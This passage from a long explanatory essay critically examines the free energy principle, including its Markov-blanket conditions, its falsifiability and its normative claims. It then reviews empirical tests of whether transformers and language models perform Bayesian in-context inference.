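3. Divide the states into internal ones, external ones and a *Markov blanket* between them. Once we know the state of the blanket, the external states tell us nothing more about the internal ones. Blanket states are *sensory* if the internal states don't influence them and *active* if the external states don't.
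4. Rewrite the flow using p. One part of it climbs towards more probable states, at a rate equal to the noise strength times the slope of log p. The other part, the *solenoidal* flow, circles around without making the state more or less probable. Climbing log p is the same as lowering the surprise, −log p.
5. Read the internal states as beliefs. Each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and with a distribution of external states. Pair the two, so that the average internal state stands for a belief q about what is outside.

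The variational free energy is then

F = D(q‖p(external | blanket)) − log p(internal, blanket)

where the upright bar means "given". As before, free energy is a divergence plus the surprise. If the divergence is zero, or the same everywhere, then whatever lowers the surprise also lowers the free energy.

Friston and colleagues apply the free energy principle to a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the mercury's volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Each average height corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures, so we can read the height as a belief about the air temperature. We can equally well describe the thermometer as an object responding to physical forces, and Friston and colleagues accept both descriptions.

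Step 4 holds even for very simple objects. Suppose a spring holds a bead in thick oil while random collisions push it around. At a distance x from the centre, the spring pulls the bead back at a speed of 2x. If the noise strength is 1, the bead's positions follow a bell curve whose logarithm is −x² plus a constant. The slope of this logarithm is −2x, which is the bead's flow. In Friston's terms the bead is "self-evidencing", because it moves towards the states that are most probable for a bead of its kind. But the spring and the noise produce the bell curve, so the new description adds nothing to what we knew about them. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) acknowledges that one can write a flow this way "by a simple mathematical fact and independently of the FEP". The talk of beliefs comes from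 steps 3 and 5, and critics have concentrated on those steps and on the form of step 4 that links them.

### Gaps in the original proof

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) examined the argument Friston published in 2013. They first noticed that some papers define the blanket by requiring that internal and external states influence each other only through it, while others require the statistical independence described in step 3. They constructed systems that meet either condition without the other.

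Two leaky buckets in the same rain can meet the first condition without meeting the second. The rain affects both buckets, and neither bucket affects the other. But even if we know how hard it is raining now, finding the first bucket full makes it more likely that the second is full, because both collected the earlier rain. The buckets are therefore not statistically independent given the present rain.

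A boat in a whirlpool shows the reverse. Let y be its distance east of the centre and b its distance north, in metres, with time in minutes:

dy/dt = −y + b + noise

db/dt = −y − b + noise

The water carries the boat clockwise and draws it inwards, while gusts of equal strength push it in all directions. Each coordinate directly affects how the other changes. Yet in the steady state the two are independent, so knowing how far north the boat is doesn't help us estimate how far east it is.

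The next gap concerned the belief q. In 2013 Friston had the internal state itself, rather than its average, encode q, and asserted that a suitable q always exists. Biehl and colleagues found systems that have a blanket by both definitions but in which no such q reproduces the flow. If q may also depend on the blanket states, a suitable q always exists, but only because we can then set it equal to the correct answer.

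Even where a suitable belief exists, it may be badly wrong. For the flow to match, the divergence only has to stay constant as the internal and active states change, although Friston had concluded that it must be zero. Suppose a thermometer's scale is printed 10 degrees too high. If, given the state of the blanket, the air temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the thermometer's belief is the same curve moved up by 10 degrees, then the divergence is 10²/2 = 50 at every temperature. Free energy equals the surprise plus 50 everywhere, so its slopes are the same as for an accurate thermometer.

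Biehl and colleagues also examined a later version that rules out solenoidal flow between certain groups of states. Combined with the condition on influences, this stops sensory states from directly affecting internal states and active states from directly affecting external states, so the names "sensory" and "active" no longer seem to fit.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They agreed that neither definition of the blanket implies the other, and said that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from *sparse coupling*, in which no state responds to all the others. Early papers had not made this explicit. They discounted the counterexamples about belief because the average internal state encodes the belief, which the 2013 paper also didn't specify. For the misprinted thermometer, they said that the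 size of the divergence doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, but added that nothing guarantees this. In their view, a system that settles into a steady state "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

This repairs much of the mathematics but weakens the conclusion. If a thermometer that is always wrong by 10 degrees "approximates Bayesian inference", then that phrase no longer implies that a system's beliefs are anywhere near the truth. As an alternative, Friston and colleagues stipulate that q is the exact posterior. This makes the beliefs accurate only by definition, and it doesn't specify how the internal states encode them.

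Using averages also makes it less clear where the beliefs are. The average internal state, given the blanket, depends only on the blanket, just as we could calculate the average height of a mercury column from the mercury's temperature and volume without looking at the column. Biehl and colleagues therefore question whether the internal states hold beliefs at all. They regard the newer version as a separate proposal, which their counterexamples do not refute.

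### How many systems qualify?

A theorem that holds only under narrow conditions can still be valuable, but it can't be a theory of everything that persists. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tried to find out how narrow the principle's conditions are. They studied linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, and assumed that the parts influence one another only weakly. These are the simplest systems that can have both a sensing-and-acting loop and a steady state away from equilibrium, and their steady states can be calculated.

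The analysis assumed that internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket. The two were then approximately statistically independent when the influences were very weak. Beyond that approximation, independence usually required the effects passing through the sensory and active states to cancel out. Some special arrangements, such as a loop in which influence travels in only one direction, kept independence without this cancellation at the next level of precision, but most of them also lost it when the influences became stronger.

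The restrictions on solenoidal flow were more demanding. In these systems, they generally required each group of states to affect its neighbour as much as its neighbour affected it. Animals don't interact with their surroundings this symmetrically. For example, light from a tree changes the retina a great deal, but the retina has almost no effect on the light.

One requirement, the pairing of average internal states with average external states in step 5, did hold widely, but it also held without a Markov blanket. A reliable match between internal and external states is therefore not evidence that a blanket separates them.

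These results don't settle whether the conditions hold in brains, which are neither linear nor weakly coupled. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and more complicated influences to make the conditions harder to meet, but they mention work on chaotic oscillators that suggests the opposite. Still, the principle's supporters derived much of it for systems with bell-curve distributions, of which linear systems are the standard example. If the conditions usually fail in linear systems, anyone applying the principle to a brain or a network has to check that they hold.

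### The average of the changes and the change in the average

Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem that remains even when the conditions hold. It is easiest to see with two neighbouring rooms that leak heat into each other and to the outdoors. Let y and b be the number of degrees by which each room is above its usual temperature, with time in hours:

dy/dt = −y + 0.5b + noise

db/dt = −b + 0.5y + noise

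The noise is equally strong in both rooms. In the steady state, the average of y for a given b is half of b. If we read the second room's thermometer and find that b is 2, our best guess for y is 1.

The *average of the dynamics* is how fast y changes, averaged over all the occasions when b is 2. It is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so on average the first room's temperature doesn't change. The *dynamics of the average* is how fast our best guess changes as b changes. On average b changes by −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5 degrees an hour, so our best guess falls by 0.75 degrees an hour.

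Six minutes later, b has dropped to about 1.85, but the first room is still at about 1 on average. Someone who looks only at the second room's thermometer will guess 0.925 for the first room, which is too low because it ignores what b was six minutes earlier.

In the argument, the slope of the free energy describes the average rate at which a system's states change. But to claim that the system's most likely states change as though it were updating its beliefs, we need the rate at which its average state changes. These two rates differ for the rooms, even though the rooms influence each other symmetrically, as the argument requires.

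The gap can be wider with solenoidal flow. Aguilera and colleagues describe a system that spirals inwards while its average flow, given b, points away from the centre. We can produce this in the whirlpool by doubling the effect of b on y, so that dy/dt = −y + 2b. Boats 1 metre north of the centre are then, on average, 0.2 metres east of it and moving further east at 1.8 metres a minute. Someone who looked only at that average would expect the boats to leave, but without the gusts every boat would spiral into the centre.

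Friston and colleagues had already written that the Bayesian interpretation holds only on average, and compared this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues answer that such averages may reveal little about any one system. A population of animals might, on average, maximise the number of genes it passes on, but what one animal does next depends on its own history. The comparison with brain recordings also leaves out that neuroscientists can check whether individual responses resemble the average. In the whirlpool example, the individual responses would not resemble it.

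Another version of the principle assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of momentary states. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, describe the surprise of a path as its distance from the expected path. Since a path includes its own past, this version can take into account the earlier temperature of the second room. But they also write that their approach formalises the truism that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average", and no experiment could contradict that truism.

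### Is it a mistake to ask whether the principle is true?

Ramstead and colleagues agree that no experiment could refute the principle. They compare trying to do so to trying to falsify calculus, and think we can test only particular models built with the principle. Andrews considers the principle a mathematical structure without a construal, which would specify what it represents. She likewise thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether the principle is true, and doesn't count its emptiness against it. Researchers have used the principle to defend both materialism and dualism, and to argue both that the mind is in the brain and that it extends into the world. This makes sense if the principle itself supports none of these views.

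If the free energy principle is like calculus, however, it can't by itself explain why an animal learns about its surroundings. Calculus alone doesn't explain why a planet's orbit is an ellipse. That explanation also needs a law of gravity, which could have been different. Lotus seeds have germinated after lying dormant for more than a thousand years. The principle applies to a dormant seed as fully as to a mouse in a maze, because the seed persists too, but the seed hasn't learned anything. An explanation of the mouse's learning must therefore include something that is true of mice and not of seeds.

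Someone who wants to know how mice learn could therefore ignore the free energy principle and start with a hypothesis about mice. That would be a mistake if the principle made good hypotheses easier to find or to calculate with, as the principle of least action does in mechanics. To find out whether it does, we have to compare the models it leads to with others.

Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, thinks that the principle's generality is harmful. The article discusses Bayesian theories of the brain in general and describes how their supporters can change their claims to suit the results. They write that neurons encode prediction errors when results fit, but otherwise they write that the brain only behaves *as if* it were Bayesian, adjust the prior, call the inference "suboptimal", or move the claim from single neurons to populations. Any of these changes could be reasonable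 in a particular case, but if all of them are always available, no result can count against the theory. Mangalam also cites the philosopher Daniel Williams, who has argued that the free energy principle's universal scope protects it in this way.

Mangalam proposes stating in advance what would refute each specific theory. For example, many researchers think that certain neurons signal the difference between the brain's prediction and its input. Identical responses to expected and unexpected stimuli would count against this theory, but different responses wouldn't be enough to confirm it. An odd note in a series of identical ones produces a distinctive electrical response, which could be a prediction error but could also occur because neurons have adapted to the repeated note. An experiment would have to distinguish these explanations. It still wouldn't test the free energy principle, which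 is compatible with both. Mangalam's complaint doesn't show that every Bayesian model of the brain is wrong, but it is a good reason to be wary when someone cites the principle as support for one.

### The map and the territory

Critics have also accused supporters of confusing the map with the territory, by treating inference as something the system does when it is only a feature of the scientist's model. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston reply in their two papers that this accusation is itself a fallacy. In the later paper, revised in 2025, they distinguish two things that people often confuse. The *generative model* is the scientist's description of how the internal, blanket and external states depend on one another. The *variational density* is the belief about the outside that the internal states appear to encode. They agree that saying the brain contains the generative model would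 arguably be a fallacy, but they say their theory does not require that claim.

Ramstead and colleagues successfully defend the principle against the charge, but they do so by claiming less. They call inference "a useful explanatory fiction" and stipulate that the divergence between belief and truth vanishes. They write that a system can obey the principle without literally performing inference. Someone who accepts this can't cite the principle to support a mechanistic claim, such as that one group of neurons holds a prior and another combines it with the evidence.

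They also write that internal states are unobservable by construction, so we may tell any story about them that the observable evidence supports well enough. This may be reasonable for a cell that we can study only from outside, but it doesn't suit an artificial neural network, where researchers can test such stories by changing the activations.

The earlier paper makes a bolder claim, that the principle gives the best possible model of a system. The reasoning is that minimising free energy is mathematically equivalent to Jaynes's method of choosing the distribution with the most entropy that agrees with what we know. "Best" here means making the best use of the information we have. Suppose we know only that the average roll of a die is 4.5. Jaynes's method gives a six a probability of about 0.35. If the die in fact shows only threes and sixes, equally often, the true probability is 0.5.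 The method gets this wrong because the average alone doesn't determine the probability of a six. Ramstead and colleagues accept this kind of failure and usually attribute it to the modeller supplying the wrong constraints. They add that when researchers study a real system, their results depend mostly on the specific model. If so, the specific model should also get most of the credit when a prediction succeeds.

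### Can one statement be both immune and informative?

A statement tells us what to expect from a system if it makes some possible observation less likely than it would otherwise be. Making that observation would then count against the statement, so no single statement can both tell us what to expect and be immune to all observations.

Euler's theorem about bridges is no exception, because it explained the failed walks only together with a map, which could have been wrong. The free energy principle can be informative in the same way if its conditions hold for some systems and not for others, and someone checks which. It can't also apply to everything that persists. Much of the dispute comes from using one name for these four statements:

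| Statement | What would count against it | What it tells us about a system |
|---|---|---|
| If a system meets certain conditions, we can write its flow in terms of free energy | A mathematical counterexample, like those of Biehl and colleagues | Nothing until someone checks the conditions |
| Everything that persists meets the conditions | A persisting system that doesn't | That it has a steady state and a blanket |
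| We can describe everything that persists as if it made inferences | Nothing, if we may choose the beliefs to fit | Nothing |
| This system has this prior and learns by this rule | A failed forecast | What it should do next |

The second statement is the interesting one, but it is probably false as it stands. Many of the linear systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied persist without a blanket. Supporters can avoid this problem by defining a "thing" as whatever has a blanket, as Friston and colleagues do, but that makes the statement true by definition, and it no longer covers everything that persists in the ordinary sense. The assumption of a steady state is also doubtful. Sánchez-Cañizares (2021), in *The Free Energy Principle*, points out that it is controversial whether a steady state can cover an organism's whole life. For example, a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly doesn't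 keep returning to the same states.

Sánchez-Cañizares is nevertheless fairly sympathetic to the principle, and argues instead against "Markovian monism", a philosophical interpretation in which the mathematics reveals how mind and matter are related. The mathematics describes each internal state both as a physical state and as a belief about the outside. But that duality comes from dividing the world into inside and outside at the start, so the argument is circular. Sánchez-Cañizares thinks the circularity is harmless in science, where researchers may begin with assumptions they can't justify and see how far they get.

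Friston and colleagues describe a use of this kind. To build a thermometer, they would start with a model of how air temperature affects the device, rather than with the equations of motion, and then design something that moves down the slope of the corresponding free energy. We can judge this design method by whether it produces better systems than other methods do. Similarly, in the experiment on cultured rat neurons, the forecast of later learning came from a particular circuit model with a particular learning rule. If the forecast had failed, the researchers could have replaced the rule and kept the principle, so the forecast's success can't be strong evidence for the principle.

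### Does persisting give a system a standard to meet?

The free energy principle could matter even if it predicts nothing, provided it establishes a standard for error. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has argued that it does something like this. Brains learn largely without a teacher, so it is puzzling what makes a prediction wrong by the brain's own standard and not just by an observer's. Hohwy interprets the principle as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. Such a system has to keep returning to a limited range of states, and if its free energy remains high, it is probably leaving them. Its own existence therefore supplies the standard. On this reading, experiments could not refute the principle, but we could use it to judge whether a theory of perception or action leaves room for a system to correct itself.

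Ramstead and colleagues write that a system with a bad model of its surroundings will probably move into states uncharacteristic of it, like a fish out of water, and will cease to exist as that kind of thing.

A thing that merely persists has no standard it can fail to meet. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong, but it is still a calculator. If a thing counts as minimising free energy for as long as it exists, however, it can't fail to do so while it exists, and afterwards nothing is left that could fail. A pebble doesn't succeed by lasting a million years or make a mistake by crumbling. Andrews writes that a system "prefers" its usual states only in a statistical sense, as a ball likes to roll downhill.

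Hohwy's supporters could reply that failure comes in degrees. A fish on the deck of a boat stays alive for several minutes while its states are very surprising for a fish, so it can be failing before it dies. This is a better position, but it makes the standard depend on what is usual, and what is usual may be bad. If someone's heart has beaten irregularly 95% of the time for ten years, then relative to that person's own steady state an irregular beat has a surprise of 0.05 and a regular one has a surprise of 3.0, so by this standard the regular beat is the error.

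If we compared the patient with healthy people instead, the standard would depend on which group we chose, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. A biologist might say that hearts evolved to pump blood steadily, which does give a standard that a living patient's heart can fail to meet. But that is a fact about evolution, and we can state it without free energy.

We could also make the norm conditional and say that the fish ought to get back into the water if it is to survive. This is true because of how gills work, but it applies only if survival is the goal. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards, so the journey would be a mistake if the standard were their own survival.

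The argument from existence is weaker still for most artificial neural networks, because their continued existence doesn't depend on giving right answers. If a network that reads medical scans misses most of the tumours, its weights can stay on a disk as long as an accurate network's, unless somebody deletes them. Its misses are errors because a hospital uses it to find tumours.

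## When could the claim that a transformer does Bayesian inference fail?

When people train a network to make predictions, the training loss measures how far it falls short of that goal. If researchers generate the training data themselves, they can also calculate the best possible predictions before they examine the network. The claim that a transformer does Bayesian inference then has a definite meaning and can turn out to be false.

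### The standard comes before the network

Suppose we train a transformer to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, we pick a new coin and toss it many times, and the network has to predict each toss from the ones before it. Its loss on a toss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result. The network can learn from training how biases vary from coin to coin, but not the bias of the next coin. It has to learn that from the earlier tosses in the sequence, with its weights unchanged, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

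The *Bayesian predictor* for these sequences knows how we pick the coins but not which coin we are tossing. It averages the forecasts for all the possible coins, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After three heads in four tosses, its forecast depends on the prior:

- If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the forecast is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so heads has a probability of 4/6, or 0.667.
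- If half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%, an 80% coin is 16 times as likely to give this result (0.8³ × 0.2 against 0.2³ × 0.8). Its posterior is 16/17, and the forecast is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or 0.765.

To see why training favours these forecasts, consider all the training sequences that start with heads, heads, tails, heads. With the second prior, 16 out of 17 of them come from an 80% coin, so the next toss is heads in 76.5% of them. Whatever the network predicts after this start,

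its average loss = the Bayesian predictor's average loss + D(Bayesian forecast‖network's forecast)

The same equation holds after every possible start, and the divergence is zero only when the network's forecast matches the Bayesian one, so only the Bayesian predictor has the lowest average loss. If a network predicted 0.667 here, as if every bias were equally likely, its average loss on the next toss would be 0.033 bits higher.

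The complete class theorem lets us pick a prior after seeing the behaviour. Here the prior is the rule we used to pick the coins, so we can't adjust it to fit the network. The equation doesn't guarantee that a real network gets close to the minimum, because the network may be too small or trained too briefly.

By contrast, *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) proves a theorem that leaves nothing to test in a particular network. It concerns *belief propagation*, an algorithm in which each proposition in a web of related propositions repeatedly updates its probability from those of its neighbours. Every transformer whose feed-forward steps use the sigmoid performs a weighted version of this algorithm on some web, with "any weights — trained, random, or constructed". Even a network that gives terrible answers performs belief propagation on the bad web its weights define.

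### How close do trained transformers get?

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on six kinds of sequence and compared each network with the Bayesian predictor for its training data. The networks had two to eight layers and up to 26 million weights.

The first kind was coin tosses, with one network trained on each of the two priors above. On the same test sequences, from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower for the network trained on only those two biases than for the network trained on all biases. The difference between the two Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so each network had learned the prior it was trained on.

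In the other sequences, each token depends on the one before. For the *product source*, we can think of each of the 64 tokens as a coloured shape, with eight colours and eight shapes. The next colour depends only on the last colour, and the next shape only on the last shape. A predictor that uses this can learn two tables of 64 probabilities instead of one of 4,096. In a harder version, there are two colours and eight shapes, and the tokens' meanings change between sequences, so the network first has to infer which tokens share a colour.

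In the *shared-base source*, some tokens are common throughout a sequence, so what follows one token helps predict what follows another. The *uniform-base source* is a control without such tokens. The last kind of training used a mix of sequences from the three 64-token sources.

Two-layer networks did well on coins and fairly well where the structure was visible in the tokens. On the product source with fixed labels, their loss was at most 0.124 bits per token higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and four-layer networks reduced this gap to under 0.05. With changing labels, the two-layer networks failed. After 1,024 tokens, their loss was still 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities, while the gap for a Bayesian predictor that ignored colours and shapes was only 0.124. Four times as much training hardly helped. Eight-layer networks,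 also with extra training, reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, close to the full Bayesian predictor's 0.038.

So the claim was false for some of these networks, although they had trained on the right loss. Even the eight-layer networks were about 0.02 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor after 256 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this is the hardest stage, because the evidence has ruled out some of the roughly 259 million ways to assign the labels, but the predictor must still average over many.

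### Four predictions beyond the learning curve

A low loss on the training sources means a network's forecasts are close to the Bayesian ones on average. They could still differ on unusual sequences, which contribute almost nothing to the average. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what the Bayesian predictor would do in four further tests, in which neither it nor the network received any indication that anything had changed.

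They first shuffled the 64 labels of a product source, so that colours and shapes no longer varied independently. The Bayesian predictor's prior allows only independence, so it continues to fit two separate tables and incur extra loss. For one setting of the source, they calculated that this extra loss should approach 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens the transformer's extra loss was 2.309. Most of the difference arises because the Bayesian predictor was also still above its limit, at 2.299. The transformer's similar error is informative because a more flexible learner would have started fitting the larger table.

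Next, they replaced one or both of the tables after 256 tokens. Replacing both should add 0.345 bits per token to the loss by the end of the sequence, twice as much as replacing one, and it added 0.350 to the transformer's. The doubling is weak evidence of Bayesian inference because, as Feder and Urbanke point out, any predictor that treats colour and shape separately and in the same way would show it. But the transformer's total loss also followed the Bayesian predictor's before, during and after the change.

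The third test measured how well the transformer predicts what follows a token that is appearing for the first time in a sequence. In one setting of the shared-base source, after 64 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess and the transformer was 0.793 bits better. In the control source, where other tokens don't help predict what follows a new one, the transformer did almost no better than a uniform guess. A simpler rule, which predicts each token in proportion to how often it has appeared, did nearly as well in some settings. In another setting, the simpler rule was 0.211 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse.

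The last test concerned copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed the current token last time. To measure how much copying helped, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn how common tokens were but not which tokens followed which. When order carried no information, accounting for it made the predictions of both the ordinary transformer and the Bayesian predictor slightly worse. In a setting where order mattered, accounting for it improved predictions after 64 tokens by 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor.

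In all four tests, the expected numbers came from the rule that generated the training data, and each could have been wrong. Few rival theories would have predicted the same four results. But Feder and Urbanke write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", because all four tests check what the network predicts, not how it arrives at its predictions.

### Which prior does a network learn?

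Suppose we have a bag of coins in which every bias is equally common, but we use only two of them, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, for all the training. After three heads in four tosses, a *memorising* predictor, whose prior contains only those two coins, gives heads a probability of 0.765. A *generalising* predictor, whose prior covers the whole bag, gives 0.667. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss, but the generalising one will do better on new coins from the bag.

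Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks used to train a transformer. Each task was a hidden linear formula, and the transformer had to predict outputs from a few examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, it closely matched the memorising predictor and could not solve new tasks. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900, it solved new tasks and learned much as if the supply of training tasks were unlimited. The researchers called this behaviour non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks because it departed from the predictor with the lowest training loss.

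Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) object in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the generalising predictor is also Bayesian, if the prior is the distribution that the tasks came from. They are right, but the original prediction still fails because it was about the training tasks. They also predict when a network will resemble each of the two predictors.

Their method, *rational analysis*, comes from cognitive science and explains behaviour as the best possible, given a goal and certain limits. The network is supposed to mix the two predictors' forecasts, giving the memorising one a weight equal to the sigmoid of

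γ × N^(1−α) × (its advantage in loss) − (its penalty for complexity)

N is the number of training steps. They estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks. They fit three numbers to the behaviour of trained networks: γ, α and the exponent that converts complexity into the penalty.

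Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5, γ times the advantage in loss is 0.1, and the penalty is 10. The two predictors then have equal weight after 10,000 steps, because 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The memorising predictor's weight is 0.27 after 8,100 steps and 0.73 after 12,100. If more tasks double the penalty to 20, the weights become equal after 40,000 steps, which is four times as long.

With three numbers fitted across 11 training runs, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear formulas, and it did about as well on settings left out of the fit. It also correctly implied that the time before a network switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In the two latest switches observed, the networks memorised later than the formula predicted.

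This goes well beyond redescription, since networks could have memorised first and generalised afterwards. Networks that grok do memorise first, although on a different kind of task, so the formula isn't a general law of training. It is less clear what the "rational" reading adds to the formula. Wider networks memorised more readily, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe as a weaker penalty for complexity, fitting a new exponent for each width. The exponent fell steadily with width, so the next step would be to predict it for a width that nobody has trained.

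### A test that needs no prior

You can't always tell which prior someone holds from their forecast of the next coin toss. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who thinks every bias is equally likely. But the first person gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the second gives it 1/3.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover a network's prior by having the trained network continue a sequence many times, feeding its own predictions back in, and recording the proportion of heads in each long continuation. When the network started from an empty sequence, the distribution of these proportions was nearly the uniform prior used in training. When it started from 5 heads and 27 tails, the distribution closely followed the correct posterior. The shift from memorising to generalising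 also appeared in these recovered posteriors. But the method assumes that each continuation behaves like tosses of a single coin, and a network's continuations need not do so.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derive a test from that assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Data are *exchangeable* if their order doesn't affect their probability, as with coin tosses. Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor treats an endless sequence as exchangeable exactly when its forecasts are Bayesian for some prior over sources that produce independent results. Any such predictor must satisfy the *martingale property*: until it sees more tosses, its forecast for the next toss must be the same as for every later one.

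The predictor with the uniform prior satisfies this. After three heads in four tosses, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. By that forecast, the next toss has a 2/3 chance of being heads, which would raise the forecast to 5/7, and a 1/3 chance of being tails, which would lower it to 4/7. The weighted average of the two new forecasts is 2/3, the same as the current one. If the predictor instead moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails, the average would be 0.7, so its forecast would rise on average without any new data. The test works for any prior, which makes it suitable for language models, whose training data come from no known family of sources. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a predictor that just reports the fraction of heads so far also passes here: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

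Falck and colleagues gave language models, including Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a list of random results and had them continue it. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100. Given numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when given written descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

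Long continuations are a harsh test, as the researchers acknowledge. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 steps and in 63% of those of 100. Ignoring order is also not always right for a model trained on text. A string of zeros and ones on a web page is seldom a record of coin tosses, so a Bayesian predictor for web pages should look for patterns in it. The violations refute the claim that these models learn from a list like a Bayesian who knows that order is irrelevant. Someone could still propose a Bayesian predictor with a different family of sources, but they would have to specify that family and test it.

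Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations occur and measure how much they worsen predictions. Given 256 zeros and ones, the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights had a loss on the next symbol 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's, and the version with 14 billion had a loss 0.011 bits higher. (To avoid probabilities of zero, they first mixed 1% of equal probabilities into the models' forecasts.) These differences are small in absolute terms, but the smaller model's is roughly seven times the loss that a Bayesian predictor incurs after 256 tosses from not knowing the coin's exact bias, which is about 0.003 bits.

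Long lists also can't show that a model is Bayesian rather than merely counting. After 77 ones in 256 symbols, the fraction of ones is 0.301 and the Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior is 0.302. Short lists are more informative, and on these Chlon and colleagues found the models closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the plain fraction. But after a single 1, the plain fraction gives a 100% probability that the next symbol is 1, so almost any rule with less extreme forecasts would match the models better than the plain fraction does. Chlon and colleagues' second "non-Bayesian" rule adds one to every count, which makes it identical to the Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior.

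### Choosing actions

A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. *Thompson sampling* is a Bayesian way to choose which one to play. It draws one set of average payouts from the posterior and plays the machine with the highest payout in that set. Earlier researchers had proved that, under ideal conditions, a transformer trained to predict the best machine from a record of past plays would choose machines by Thompson sampling.

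Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether real transformers act as Bayesian samplers. If the payouts vary in a known way, the posterior depends only on how often the gambler has played each machine and how much it has paid in total. They sorted the record from the lowest payout to the highest, or replaced the payouts with others that had the same total for each machine. Neither change should affect a Bayesian sampler's choices, but both affected the choices of the original kind of transformer in every test.

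With 5,000 test cases, the statistical tests could detect very small differences, so the tiny p-values don't show that the effect is large. The network would also almost never have seen a record of steadily rising payouts in training. Redesigning the network to ignore order necessarily removed the effect of sorting, but it didn't solve the problem, because replacing the payouts still changed the choices.

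Chen and colleagues also applied the martingale test to two new versions of the transformer that predict payouts as well as actions. The first, DPT′, failed every time, but an ideal Bayesian version could also fail, because DPT′ learns to predict the best machine together with that machine's payout. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, and machine B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with equal probability. B then has a 50% chance of being the best. Half the time, an ideal DPT′ generates a play of A that pays 0.5, which leaves B's probability of being best at 50%. The other half, it generates a play of B that pays 1, never 0, which raises that probability to 100%. The average probability it assigns to B being best therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

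The second version, GDPT, avoids this bias because it learns to predict the next play and payout in records of Thompson sampling. It also failed nearly all the martingale tests. Yet on one type of machine its winnings closely followed those of Thompson sampling, so good decisions are weak evidence of Bayesian sampling.

### Does the network hold the beliefs?

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, obtained some of the closest matches between a transformer's forecasts and Bayesian ones. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. For each new input, the Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and the network trained on only 100,000, so it could not have memorised them all. Its forecasts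 diverged from the Bayesian ones by an average of about 0.0008 nats (0.0012 bits).

This rules out memorising, but the network doesn't need to consider 10¹⁸ codes to produce these forecasts. It can cross off the outputs it has seen and divide the probability equally among the rest. That shortcut gives the exact posterior forecast, so we can't tell from the forecasts whether the network represents anything about whole codes.

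Another task used a *hidden Markov model*, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols whose probabilities depend on the state. A forecaster has to keep revising its belief about the current state. The transformer's forecasts were even closer to the Bayesian ones, with a divergence of about 0.0001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues also found that in Mamba, a type of network that replaces attention with a running summary, the last layer's activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. They describe their main claim as one about the function from inputs to outputs. The clusters show that the activations contain information about the hidden state, but they don't show whether the network uses it.

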